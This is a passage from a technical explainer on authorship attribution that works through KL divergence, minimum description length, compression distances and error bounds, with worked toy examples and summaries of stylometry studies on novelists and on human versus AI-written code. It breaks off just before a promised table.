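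KL divergence subtracts the entropy, so it is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Using Relative Entropy for Authorship Attribution* (Zhao, Zobel and Vines, 2006) applies it under its other name, relative entropy. It still fails the remaining requirements for a distance, symmetry and the triangle inequality. For A and B it happens to be 0.25 bits in both directions, because their proportions mirror each other. For A and writer C, who uses the three words equally often, it is 0.085 bits for A's text under C's model and 0.082 for C's text under A's model. The triangle inequality fails because the divergence from A to B, 0.25 bits, is greater than the sum of the divergences from A to C and from C to B, which is 0.085 + 0.082, or 0.167.

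Cross-entropy can be finite in one direction and infinite in the other. Let E be a writer who uses "and" and "but" equally often and never uses "while". The cross-entropy of E's text is 0.5 bits per word higher under A's model than under E's own. The cross-entropy of A's text under E's model is infinite, because a quarter of A's words are "while", which has probability zero in E's model.

In practice such a zero usually comes from a small sample. An investigator who has only ten of E's conjunctions, five "and"s and five "but"s, cannot know that E never writes "while". The usual remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability from words that occur in the sample to words that do not. Adding 1 to each count gives "while" a probability of 1/13, and the divergence of A from E's model becomes 0.26 bits. Adding 0.1 instead gives "while" about 1/103, and the divergence becomes 0.93 bits. The measured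 distance therefore depends partly on the choice of smoothing. Neural language models avoid zeros because their output layer gives every token some probability, but the probability of a word that an author has never used still depends largely on the model's design and training.

### The margin

Suppose that A wrote the questioned document. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, so the document's average surprisal per token is:

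under B's model: H(P_A,Q_B) = H(P_A) + D(P_A‖Q_B)

under A's model: H(P_A,Q_A) = H(P_A) + D(P_A‖Q_A)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the margin:

margin = D(P_A‖Q_B) − D(P_A‖Q_A)

A's entropy appears in both lines and cancels, so the margin is the misfit of B's model to A's writing minus the misfit of A's own model. The margin is positive whenever Q_A is closer to A's true distribution than Q_B is, so an author's model can be poor as long as it fits that author's writing better than rival models do. The larger the margin, the less text a decision needs.

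The margin of 0.25 bits in the toy case depends on the models being perfect. If the investigator had so little of A's writing that Q_A gave all three words the same probability, the misfit would be 0.085 bits and the margin would fall to 0.165. If Q_A wrongly gave "but" a probability of 1/2 and the other two words 1/4 each, the misfit would be 0.25 bits and the margin would fall to zero.

Entropy cancels only in a comparison, so we can't tell who wrote a text from a single loss figure (loss is the machine learning term for average surprisal per token). Under A's model, E's writing has an average loss of 1.5 bits per word, the same as A's own writing. A writer who used only the word "and" would have a loss of 1 bit, lower than A's. An investigator who attributed to A every text with a loss of at most 1.5 bits would therefore accept both writers' texts as A's.

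*Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023), a study of a seventeenth-century Spanish playwright, uses the perplexity of a text under an author's model directly as a distance. This works for ranking the candidate authors of one play, but it would not show which of two plays is closer to Tirso's style, since one play might have a lower perplexity only because it is more formulaic.

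### Eight novelists

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tried the comparison on Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each author, they trained a small version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch, so that it learned English only from that author's books.

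Stropkay and colleagues trained each model on exactly 643,041 tokens, because more training text would have given some authors better models. They could not use more because only that much of Fitzgerald's work remains without his longest book. In each run, they held out one of an author's books at random and took a continuous passage from each of the others, with the passage's length proportional to the book's. They did this ten times per author.

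They stopped training each model when its loss on the training text fell to 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits, per token. They chose this threshold by reading text that the Baum and Thompson models generated. Stopping at the same loss does not make the models equally good, because loss combines the author's entropy with the model's misfit. A repetitive author's model can reach 3.0 while still fitting the author poorly, and a less predictable author's model may reach it only by memorising passages, which does not help it predict a new book.

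In every run, each author's held-out book had its lowest loss under that author's own model, so the likelihood rule made no errors. The 80 decisions are not independent, however. Ten draws from the collection's six Twain books, for instance, must repeat some of them. Some held-out books also shared content with the training text. The two volumes of Melville's *Mardi* count as separate books, and *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn* have characters in common.

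Stropkay and colleagues then tested the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under Baum's name but which most scholars now believe Thompson wrote. It had a lower loss under the Thompson models than under the Baum models. As a check, the same models also identified the author of a non-Oz book by each writer. The Oz case is the best-controlled comparison in the study because all the training books for both writers belong to the same series. But if the fifteenth book introduced characters who return in Thompson's later books, their names would lower its loss under her models, whoever wrote it.

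To find out which words mattered, Stropkay and colleagues retrained the models on three altered versions of the texts. They replaced all function words with a single marker in the first, did the same to all content words in the second, and replaced every word with its part of speech in the third. They then tested whether each author's model gave a significantly lower loss (p < 0.001) to that author's held-out books than to other authors' books. All eight models passed on the intact texts, six on content words alone, five on function words alone, and three on parts of speech.

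These counts do not measure attribution. The test keeps the model fixed and changes the text, so the authors' entropies no longer cancel:

H(P_A,Q_A) − H(P_B,Q_A) = [H(P_A) − H(P_B)] + [D(P_A‖Q_A) − D(P_B‖Q_A)]

An author with a distinctive but unpredictable style can therefore fail. Austen's function-word models gave her own text a slightly higher average loss than they gave the other authors' texts. Her use of function words may not be distinctive, or it may be distinctive but hard to predict. Finding out which would require comparing all eight authors' function-word models on Austen's text. The counts may understate how much function words help with attribution.

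### Making the distance symmetric

Stropkay and colleagues also define a distance that is the same in both directions. Let L_j(i) be the average loss of author i's text under author j's model. Their distance is

d(i,j) = ½ {[L_j(i) − L_j(j)] + [L_i(j) − L_i(i)]}

Each bracket subtracts the loss that the model gives to its own author's text. It therefore compares two texts under one model and includes the difference between the two authors' entropies, as in the test on altered texts. To obtain a margin, one has to compare two models on one text, which means subtracting L_i(i) from L_j(i):

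d(i,j) = ½ {[L_j(i) − L_i(i)] + [L_i(j) − L_j(j)]}

The two expressions are equal because both add the losses of each author's text under the other's model and subtract the losses of each author's text under his own. The distance is therefore the average of two margins, one for texts by i and one for texts by j. We can check this for writers A and C, assuming perfect models and measuring losses in bits per word.

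| | Loss | Minus the loss of the model's author | Minus the loss of the text's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's text under A's model | 1.667 | 1.667 − 1.500 = 0.167 | 1.667 − 1.585 = 0.082 |
| A's text under C's model | 1.585 | 1.585 − 1.585 = 0 | 1.585 − 1.500 = 0.085 |
| Average | | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The choice of baseline matters a great deal before averaging. C's model gives every word the same probability, so all texts have the same loss per word under it. Subtracting the loss of C's own text under that model therefore leaves a difference of zero for A's text, although A's own model predicts A's text better than C's model does by 0.085 bits per word.

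With perfect models, d is the average of the two KL divergences. It is symmetric, and it is zero between an author and himself, but it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, A and B are 0.25 bits apart, while each is only 0.083 bits from C. No map of authors as points can reproduce such distances exactly. Stropkay and colleagues drew a three-dimensional map from the correlations between authors' losses, but offered it only as a demonstration.

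Averaging the two margins can also hide a failure. If the margin is 0.6 bits for A's texts and −0.1 bits for B's, the distance is 0.25 bits, the same as in the toy case, but the likelihood rule will attribute most long texts by B to A.

### Human and machine programmers

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, used the same symmetrised formula to compare human programmers with AI systems. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and paired each with versions written from the same description by three AI models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The OpenAI model used for C was different from the one used for Python and Java.

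For each of these four "authors", Improta and colleagues fitted 6-gram models, which predict each token from the preceding five, and tested them on held-out code. They preferred n-gram models partly because a neural model might already have seen some of the code in training. In all three languages, a tree built from the distances first separated human code from the three AI models' code.

The study also includes a real case in which a model's lowest loss was on a different author's text. The model trained on OpenAI's Python code had a perplexity of 38.3 (5.26 bits per token) on held-out OpenAI code but only 30.6 (4.94 bits per token) on DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's code is more repetitive. DeepSeek's own model had a loss of 4.31 bits per token on DeepSeek's code, 0.63 lower than the OpenAI model's, so the likelihood rule still attributes the code correctly.

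The gap was larger for human code. Models trained on Python code written by the AI systems had perplexities of 88 to 89 on human code, or about 6.5 bits per token. The model trained on human code had a cross-entropy of 5.06 bits per token, about 1.4 bits lower.

Some of this unpredictability comes from names. OpenAI's Python code had a higher entropy estimate than human code, at 5.26 bits per token compared with 5.06. Improta and colleagues then replaced all programmer-chosen names and literal values, such as variable names, with labels for their roles. The order reversed, with about 0.82 bits for OpenAI and 0.95 for humans. How predictable an author appears therefore depends on which parts of the text the investigator counts.

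The human "author" here is a population, since the functions come from about 34,000 software repositories. The human and AI functions also differed in content, even though everyone was given the same descriptions. Human functions were roughly twice as long, and Improta and colleagues suggest that the AI models left out functionality such as handling errors and unusual cases. The distance between human and machine code therefore includes differences in what the programs do as well as in how they are written.

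### Topic, period, genre and editing

Style and subject are also hard to separate for the novelists. Models trained on Baum and on Thompson each predicted the other writer's books comparatively well, which Stropkay and colleagues explain by similar writing styles, but every training book by either writer is about Oz.

KL divergence measures any difference between two distributions of texts, whatever its cause. Suppose that each text makes its topic t clear. The divergence per document then splits exactly into a part for the choice of topic and a part for the wording:

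D(P_A‖P_B) = Σ P_A(t) log₂ [P_A(t) / P_B(t)] + Σ P_A(t) D(P_A(· | t)‖P_B(· | t))

If A writes about the sea in nine documents out of ten and B in one out of ten, and they otherwise write about something else, their choice of topic contributes 2.5 bits per document, however long the document is.

Topic can have a much larger effect through the wording, because the investigator has only the estimate Q_B. Suppose that B's known writings never mention whales, and Q_B gives "whale" a probability of one in a million where A's model gives one in a thousand. Each "whale" in the questioned document then adds about 10 bits of evidence for A, roughly four times the contribution from the choice of topic, even though B might well use the word as often as A in a book about whaling.

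Juola and Baayen (2003), in *A Controlled-Corpus Experiment in Authorship Identification by Cross-Entropy*, tested the influence of topic using essays by eight Dutch students, who had all written on the same nine topics, including a retelling of *Little Red Riding Hood*. Cross-entropy distances grouped the essays very strongly by topic. Essays were also closer than average if they shared an author or genre, or if their writers were in the same year at university. Since every student covered every topic, topic alone could not identify the author. In disputes between two students, cross-entropy identified the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and restricting it to function words raised this to 86 per cent.

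Without such a design, a method may identify authors largely by topic. Zechner, in *Cross-Topic Author Identification*, found that common methods based on the frequencies of words and parts of speech are sensitive to topic in Swedish literature, and concluded that this casts doubt on much of the earlier research. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls this the content-confound problem, in which a model associates an author with a topic instead of a style. In some settings, topic alone is enough to name the author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested the language model Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers in computational linguistics. Given only a paper's title and abstract, and asked to name one senior and one junior researcher on the topic, the model named at least one of the paper's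 authors in 53 per cent of cases. Accuracy was higher with the full text, so topic was not the only clue.

A shared book can have the same effect as a shared topic. In work on Czech authors, Hajič and co-authors argue that methods often recognise a book rather than its author, which inflates reported accuracy. Stropkay and colleagues reduced this risk by holding out whole books.

Writers of the same period also resemble one another, and *Guess who?* observes that its poetry model captured the style of the time along with individual styles. *Back to the Cave of Shadows* warns that an editor's or publisher's house style can distort an author's original words. If A's known writings all come from one publisher and B's from another, the margin will include the difference between the two house styles. The formula has no term that separates the influence of period or publisher from the writer's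 own habits.

Still, some of the gap does seem to come from the person. *Consistent yet Contextual* tested 2,669 authors on Reddit, using a statistical model of each author's styles rather than cross-entropy. Reddit is divided into subreddits, communities with their own topics, readers and norms. Accuracy was lower when the known and questioned writings came from different subreddits than when the same number of documents were divided at random, but it remained strong. Investigators can also control for context by choosing known writings that match across candidates in topic, genre, period and publisher. Any remaining difference in these will count as evidence about the author.

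## What does the minimum description length principle add?

Most of the toy calculations so far took each writer's distribution as known. In practice an investigator learns Q_A from a sample and must decide how closely to fit it. A model that gives A's known writings a probability of 1 fits them perfectly but gives anything else A wrote a probability of 0. The minimum description length (MDL) principle addresses this by counting the description of the model as part of the code. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) introduced the idea for time series. The number of digits needed to write down a sequence depends on the model, and minimising that number determines both the number of parameters and their values.

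### The two-part code

Rissanen's original code has two parts. The first describes a hypothesis H, which here is one particular distribution, and the second stores the data D using that distribution. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L is a length in bits and L(D | H) is the total surprisal of the data under H. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the trade-off with curves drawn through points on a graph. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, but it usually predicts new points badly. Its many coefficients also take many bits to describe, so a simpler curve with small errors has the shorter total description.

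Suppose that A's known writings contain 16 connectives: eight "and"s, four "but"s and four "while"s. With the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, these words take 24 bits to encode. The recipient also needs the proportions, which the sender can supply by transmitting two of the counts, since the third follows by subtraction. Each count is a whole number from 0 to 16 and takes log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits, so the total is 32.2 bits. If the model instead gives all three words the same probability, the sender doesn't need to transmit any counts, and the sample takes 25.4 bits. By this reckoning, 16 words are too few to justify claiming that A prefers "and", even though A does prefer it.

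### What a parameter costs

This code describes the counts more precisely than necessary. A sample of n words cannot distinguish between two proportions that are closer together than about 1/√n. Rounding a proportion by that amount adds only a roughly constant number of bits to the data, however long the text, because the extra cost per word depends on the square of the rounding error. Each parameter therefore has about √n distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits. For a model with k parameters, the cost is

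(k/2) log₂ n

plus a constant that does not depend on n. With 10,000 words, each parameter costs about 6.6 bits, compared with 13.3 for an exact count. Rissanen (1986), in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, proved a lower bound on code length, which shows that no code can do appreciably better on average, except for a negligible set of parameter values.

The formula holds for well-behaved models such as tables of word frequencies, and in general only when k is much smaller than n. A model that predicts each word from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, has about 25 million free parameters. Hamilton's known writings in the *Federalist* study came to 94,000 words, so the formula would be meaningless for such a model. Grünwald also warns that the choice of code for the hypotheses is partly arbitrary. For many kinds of model, any fixed code leads to the true distribution given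 enough data, but different codes can favour different hypotheses on a short sample, and attribution often depends on short samples.

### Predicting before learning

A sender can avoid describing the model at all by encoding each word with a model learned only from the words before it, and then updating the model. The decoder can make the same updates, as in arithmetic coding. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, based a general approach to statistics on this idea, which Rissanen reached independently the same year. Dawid called it "prequential", which Skouras and Dawid (1999), in *On efficient probability forecasting systems*, explain as "predictive sequential".

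For the toy connectives, we can use add-one smoothing as the learning rule. After n words, of which n_w were the word w, the next word is w with probability (n_w + 1)/(n + 3). The sequence "and, and, while" receives the probabilities 1/3, 2/4 and 1/5, which multiply to 1/30, or 4.9 bits. A's true distribution needs 4 bits, so the cost of learning is 0.9 bits. The order of the words makes no difference to the total, because any sequence with the counts a, b and c has the probability

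2 · a! · b! · c! / (a + b + c + 2)!

The 16 connectives therefore take 27.0 bits, 3.0 more than with the best-fitting proportions. Sixty-four connectives in the same proportions take 100.9 bits, an excess of 4.9. Quadrupling the sample raises the excess by 1.9 bits, close to the 2 bits that the formula predicts for two free parameters. For the larger sample, the code also becomes shorter than the one based on equal probabilities, which needs 101.4 bits.

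Without the added 1, the first "while" after two "and"s would make the code length infinite. The method guards against overfitting because it scores the model on each word before using that word to fit the model.

Two-part and prequential codes are both universal codes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that such codes are necessary because a family of distributions does not by itself determine a code. One must first turn the family into a single distribution that compresses the data nearly as well as the family's best-fitting member. Delétang and colleagues used a two-part code for neural networks when they added the size of a network to the size of the compressed text. They note that a prequential code would count the training program instead of the trained weights. This gives shorter codes for networks with very many parameters, but the encoder and decoder must both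 train the network as they go.

### Unequal samples and unequal models

Attribution by likelihood fits into this scheme as the last stretch of a sequential code. Let a and b be the known writings of A and B, and let x be the questioned document. If A wrote x, the natural way to store all three texts is to code x after a, at a total cost of L(ax) + L(b). If B wrote it, the total is L(a) + L(bx). The saving from naming A is

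[L(bx) − L(b)] − [L(ax) − L(a)]

Each bracket is the number of extra bits needed to encode x after one candidate's known writings, so the difference is the log-likelihood ratio. MDL therefore adds no separate penalty for the author models when comparing candidates, provided the investigator encodes everyone's texts by the same method.

Learning the parameters still affects the result if one candidate left more writing than another. Learning adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits in total, so a word that follows m known words takes roughly 0.72 k/m bits more than it would under the true distribution. If each author model consists of word frequencies with 1,000 free parameters, and the investigator has 10,000 words by A and 100,000 by B, the excess is about 0.072 bits per word for A's model and 0.007 for B's. This puts A at a disadvantage of 0.065 bits per word, or 130 bits over a document of 2,000 words.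 If the true word frequencies of the two writers differ by less than 0.065 bits per word, the likelihood rule will tend to attribute A's texts to B. A longer questioned document makes this mistake more likely.

One remedy is to give every model the same amount of text, as Stropkay and colleagues did with their eight novelists, although this discards some of the writing by better-documented candidates. Another is to start every author model from the frequencies of general English, so that a small sample changes it only slightly. The model of a poorly documented writer then fits about as well as general English does, or somewhat better. Mosteller and Wallace did something similar when they moved Hamilton's and Madison's rates for "also" closer together.

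Differences in model design can have a much larger effect. In Delétang and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia, a network with 200,000 parameters compressed the text to 30.9 per cent of its size and one with 3.2 million parameters to 17.0 per cent, a gap of 1.1 bits per character. If an investigator trained the small network on A's writings and the large one on B's, a similar gap would lead the likelihood rule to attribute practically every document to B. If the investigator also counted the bits needed to describe the weights, every document would go to A instead. At 16 bits per parameter, the large network takes 48 million more bits to describe, while its better predictions save fewer than 7,000 bits on a document of 6,000 characters. The investigator therefore has to use the same design for both writers.

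A candidate with several models gains a subtler advantage if the investigator uses whichever fits the questioned document best. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, point out that enlarging a family of distributions can never worsen the fit of its best member. That member is known only after seeing the data, so the best fits to all the possible data need not add up to 1, as probabilities must. For example, if the data is a single connective, "and", "but" and "while" can each be given a probability of 1 by a different distribution, and the best fits add up to 3. If A has eight models, one per genre, and B has only one, a valid code must first specify which of A's models it uses. This takes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, which the investigator should add to A's code length.

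### One author or two?

For authorship verification, we can ask whether two texts take less space to store together or separately. A single model can learn from both texts if one person wrote them, but if two people did, it is better to start a new model for the second text.

Suppose the first text has eight "and"s, four "but"s and four "while"s, or (8, 4, 4), and the second has (4, 4, 8). Under the one-author hypothesis, the add-one rule runs through all 32 words, with counts of (12, 8, 12). Under the two-author hypothesis, it restarts after the first 16. The table gives the code lengths in bits, rounded to one decimal place, for these texts and for texts four times as long.

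| Counts in the two texts | Hypothesis | Bits with the best-fitting proportions | Cost of learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 8) | one author | 50.0 | 3.9 | 53.8 |
| (8, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 8) | two authors | 48.0 | 6.1 | 54.1 |
| (32, 16, 16) and (16, 16, 32) | one author | 199.8 | 5.8 | 205.6 |
| (32, 16, 16) and (16, 16, 32) | two authors | 192.0 | 9.8 | 201.8 |

Two models always fit at least as well as one. For the shorter texts, they save 2.0 bits, but learning a second set of proportions takes 2.2 bits, so one author is slightly preferable. If the texts are four times as long with the same proportions, the saving also quadruples, to 7.8 bits, but learning the second set takes only 4.0 bits, so two authors are preferable by 3.8 bits.

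Evidence for a single author builds up much more slowly. If both texts have the counts (8, 4, 4), describing them with one model takes 2.1 fewer bits than with two, and if the texts are four times as long, it takes only 3.9 fewer. A second model doesn't improve the fit, so the saving is just the extra bits needed to learn two models instead of one, which grow with the logarithm of the length.

These differences are also the logarithms of Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, with each probability averaged over all the parameter values its hypothesis allows. Averaging over every possible set of proportions with equal weight gives exactly the same probabilities as the add-one rule. So the shorter texts favour one author by about 1.2 to 1, and the longer ones favour two authors by about 14 to 1. If both hypotheses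 were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of two authors given the longer texts is 93 per cent.

Like any Bayes factor, this one depends on how the proportions are weighted. Adding ½ to each count instead of 1 corresponds to another standard weighting, Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to extreme proportions. Grünwald recommends it for two-symbol sequences because its code lengths come close to the best that any code can guarantee in the worst case. In the example, it increases the preference for a single author on the shorter texts from 0.3 to 1.2 bits and reduces the preference for two authors on the longer ones from 3.8 to 2.8 bits. The conclusions stay the same here, but in a borderline case the choice of weighting could change them.

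Neither weighting resembles a real population of writers. Both give a fair probability to a stranger using "while" for nine connectives out of ten, but most writers of English have broadly similar habits. A pattern that two texts share is strong evidence of a single author only if the pattern is rare. An investigator can learn how rare it is only from other people's writing, which is why LambdaG needs its reference models. The comparison also tests only whether one distribution could have produced both texts, and an essay and a letter by the same person may well be shorter to store with two models.

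### A code for a list of candidates

A universal code can also cover a closed list of candidates. Suppose that K author models are available and nobody knows which candidate wrote the text. We can average the probabilities that the models give to the whole text x:

Q_mix(x) = (1/K) [Q₁(x) + Q₂(x) + … + Q_K(x)]

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true author's term alone. If A is the true author, Q_mix(x) is therefore at least Q_A(x)/K, and taking logarithms gives

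L_mix(x) ≤ L_A(x) + log₂ K

The mixture needs at most log₂ K bits more than the code built for the right author, however long the document is. For 62 candidates, the longest list in Huang, Murakami and Grieve's experiments, that is less than 6 bits in total, or 0.006 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. A two-part code, which encodes the author's identity and then the text using that author's model, always needs the full log₂ K extra bits. Grünwald shows that a mixture code is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights.

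We can also compute the mixture one word at a time. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1/K, and the prediction for the next word is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. After seeing the word, we multiply each weight by the probability that the candidate's model gave it, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, so at each step the weights are the candidates' posterior probabilities under equal priors. The weights for writers A, B and C change as follows over the sequence "and, and, while".

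| Words read | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| and | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| and, and | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| and, and, while | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A's final weight is the same 48 per cent found earlier from the likelihoods. The mixture needs 4.5 bits for the three words, half a bit more than A's own code and well below the limit of 4 + log₂ 3, or 5.6 bits. In general, the excess over A's code is log₂ K + log₂ w, where w is A's final weight. The excess reaches its limit of log₂ K, the number of bits needed to pick one author from the list, only when the text makes A certain (w = 1).

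The bound on code length holds even if none of the models is accurate, but the weights are less reliable. On a long text, one candidate's weight will usually approach 1 even if every model is poor and the true author is not on the list. Grünwald and Roos warn that MDL and Bayesian methods can both perform badly when all the models are wrong, unless the methods are modified.

### Kolmogorov complexity and normalized compression distance

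These codes all depend on a choice of model family. Kolmogorov complexity removes that choice by defining the description length of a text as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the text.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, applies the mixture idea to all computable predictors at once. A predictor whose program is ℓ bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ), so the mixture needs at most ℓ bits more than that predictor to encode a text. The program's length replaces log₂ K. In principle, the mixture would compress a text almost as well as any author model with a short program, without anyone having to specify the model.

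Nobody can carry out this calculation, because no program can find the shortest description of every text. The length of a description also depends on the programming language used, and for short texts the constant that bounds this effect may be larger than the difference between two authors.

Normalized compression distance replaces the shortest program with an ordinary compression program. If C(x) is the compressed size of the text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x followed by y, the distance is

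NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

If x compresses to the smaller file, the numerator is the number of bits that y adds after x, and the denominator is the number of bits that y needs alone. The ratio is close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with nothing in common. Cerra, Datcu and Reinartz (2014), in *Authorship Analysis based on Data Compression*, explain that related texts compress better together because the program can reuse patterns from one in the other. Real programs do this imperfectly. Gzip, for instance, can look back only 32 kilobytes, so if x is a novel, gzip can't reuse patterns from most of it when compressing y.

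The distance uses the same file sizes as the comparison between one author and two, but it has no natural threshold for deciding between them. Because a general compressor has no built-in model of English, it can store a second English text in fewer bytes after compressing a first, so C(xy) is normally less than C(x) + C(y) even when x and y have different authors. In a verification test with a related distance, Cerra and colleagues therefore accepted a document as the candidate's only if its distance from the candidate's known writings was below the average distance among all texts in that language.

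Dividing by the larger file also makes the distance unreliable when texts differ greatly in length. Suppose the questioned document compresses to 2,000 bytes alone, A's known writings to 200,000 and B's to 20,000. The document adds 1,200 bytes after A's writings and 1,800 after B's, so A's writings predict it much better. Yet the distance is 0.996 to A and 0.990 to B, so an investigator who chose the nearest candidate would name B. Comparing the added bytes directly, as the likelihood rule does, avoids this error.

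## How much text is needed to tell two writers apart?

The likelihood rule selects a candidate even if the questioned document has only one word. How far we can trust the answer depends on how much evidence an average token carries, how much that evidence varies, how many candidates there are, and how much of their known writing survives. With exact author models and independent tokens, the probability of error falls exponentially as the document gets longer. It falls more slowly, and may never reach zero, when the models are fitted to samples of human writing.

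### A random walk with a drift

An investigator can read the questioned document one word at a time and keep a running total of the log-likelihood ratios. In the toy example, where each "and" adds 1 bit and each "while" subtracts 1, the total rises by an average of 0.25 bits per word if A wrote the text and falls by 0.25 if B did. *Hypothesis testing asymptotics II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes such a total as a random walk, a sum of independent random steps. Its drift, or average step, is D(P_A‖P_B) for A's texts and −D(P_B‖P_A) for B's. With fitted models, the drift for A's texts is the margin.

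The steps vary around this average. For A's texts, the average of their squares is 0.75, so their variance is 0.75 − 0.25² = 0.6875 and their standard deviation is 0.83 bits. Over n independent words, the total averages 0.25n bits, while its standard deviation grows only to 0.83√n bits. After 10 connectives, the total averages 2.5 bits with a standard deviation of 2.6, so it often points to the wrong writer. After 60 connectives, it averages 15 bits with a standard deviation of 6.4.

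The sum of many such steps roughly follows a normal distribution, which falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1 per cent of the time. The error therefore reaches 1 per cent at about

n = (2.33 × σ / m)²

where m is the margin and σ is the standard deviation of the ratio per token. For the toy example this gives about 60 connectives. The exact error at that length, counting a tie as half an error, is about 1.1 per cent.

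If the standard deviation stays the same, a quarter of the margin requires sixteen times as much text. In a hypothetical example with a standard deviation of 1 bit per token, a margin of 0.2 bits requires 136 tokens, and a margin of 0.05 bits requires about 2,170.

With perfect models, σ would shrink along with the margin, because two writers with nearly identical habits give most tokens nearly the same probability. For similar writers, the variance in squared bits is about 2.9 times the margin in bits. A margin of 0.05 bits would then give a standard deviation of only 0.38 bits, and about 310 tokens would be enough. Errors in fitted models add noise that carries no information about the author, and in this illustration that noise accounts for the other 1,850 tokens or so.

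### Why no test beats the likelihood ratio

An investigator deciding whether A or B wrote a text can err by rejecting a text that A wrote or by accepting B's text as A's. A likelihood-ratio test accepts a text as A's if its likelihood under A, divided by its likelihood under B, exceeds a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from the 1930s, shows that with a suitable threshold, this test has the lowest probability of accepting B's texts among all tests that reject A's texts with at most some chosen probability.

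Suppose the threshold is 8. Every text on the list is then more than 8 times as probable under A as under B, and every other text is at most 8 times as probable. If we swap some texts on the list for others with the same total probability under A, the texts we remove have less than an eighth of that probability under B, and the texts we add have at least an eighth. The swap therefore makes the test accept B's writing more often. (If many texts sit exactly at the threshold, the test may have to decide those at random.)

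Counting commas or measuring sentence lengths cannot improve on the likelihood ratio, because the ratio already takes the whole text into account. If both candidates are equally plausible and both errors equally serious, the best threshold is 1, which gives the likelihood rule. The lemma holds for texts of any length, even if the tokens are not independent, but it requires the true distributions P_A and P_B. A ratio of fitted models has no such guarantee, and a simple count of function words may do better if the models are badly fitted.

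### How fast the errors disappear

A court may care more about one error than the other. Suppose it tolerates a probability ε of rejecting A's own text, say 5 per cent, and wants the probability β of attributing B's text to A to be as low as possible. Stein's lemma, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* proves with the likelihood-ratio test, states that for long texts the lowest achievable value is roughly

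β ≈ 2^(−n D(P_A‖P_B))

More exactly, −(1/n) log₂ β approaches the KL divergence as n grows, for any ε between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is therefore the error exponent, the rate at which the error falls. The lemma assumes that the tokens are independent draws from one of two known distributions. According to the lecture notes, it also holds for ergodic sources if the long-run divergence per token replaces D.

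Stein's lemma gives an estimate of 20/0.25 = 80 connectives to reduce β to one in a million, or 20 bits, but this ignores the variation in the total evidence. Zhou, Tan and Motani (2018), in *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification*, describe a refinement by Volker Strassen that subtracts 1.64σ√n bits from the evidence when ε is 5 per cent. This raises the requirement to about 146 connectives.

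If both errors matter, the relevant exponent is the Chernoff information:

C = −min log₂ Σ P_A(x)^(1−λ) P_B(x)^λ

where the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. Under the same assumptions as Stein's lemma, the average of the two errors falls roughly as 2^(−nC) with the best test. The prior probabilities of A and B do not affect this rate, as long as neither is zero. In the toy example, the minimum is at λ = 1/2, where the sum is 0.957, so C is 0.063 bits per word, about a quarter of the KL divergence.

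The difference arises because the two tests set different thresholds for the random walk's total. Stein's test can set its threshold just below 0.25n bits, the total that A's texts usually reach. B's texts average −0.25n, so the test mistakes a text by B for one by A only if its total is almost 0.5n bits above that average. A balanced test sets the threshold at zero, so a deviation of half that size is enough. In a normal distribution, the exponent of the error probability is proportional to the square of the deviation, so halving the deviation reduces the exponent to a quarter.

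An investigator who can obtain more text as needed can decide sooner with a sequential test. The investigator keeps reading until the total reaches a fixed upper or lower limit. In the toy example, with limits of 7 and −7 bits, this test identifies the wrong writer in 1 of 129 cases and uses 28 connectives on average, compared with about 60 for a similar error rate in a document of fixed length. The average is lower because some texts happen to contain strong evidence early. The method is useful for a long correspondence, but a single short letter may end before the total reaches either limit.

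### What more candidates cost

With K equally plausible candidates, the evidence for A has to outweigh all the others together. If every rival is d bits behind A, the posterior probability of A is

1 / [1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−d)]

With 50 candidates, A needs a lead of log₂ 49, or 5.6 bits, to be more likely than not the author, and 12.2 bits to reach 99 per cent. Against a single rival, 6.6 bits is enough for 99 per cent. For large K, having K candidates instead of two therefore raises the required lead by about log₂ K bits. For 50 candidates, this takes 28 more tokens at a margin of 0.2 bits per token.

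A longer list also makes it more likely that some wrong candidate fits the text well by chance. If each of the K − 1 rivals beats A with probability p, the probability that at least one does is at most (K − 1)p. With 50 candidates, a p of about 1 in 4,900 is enough to keep this total at 1 per cent. The following table applies the normal approximation to this stricter requirement. The figures are illustrative and assume that all rivals have the same margin.

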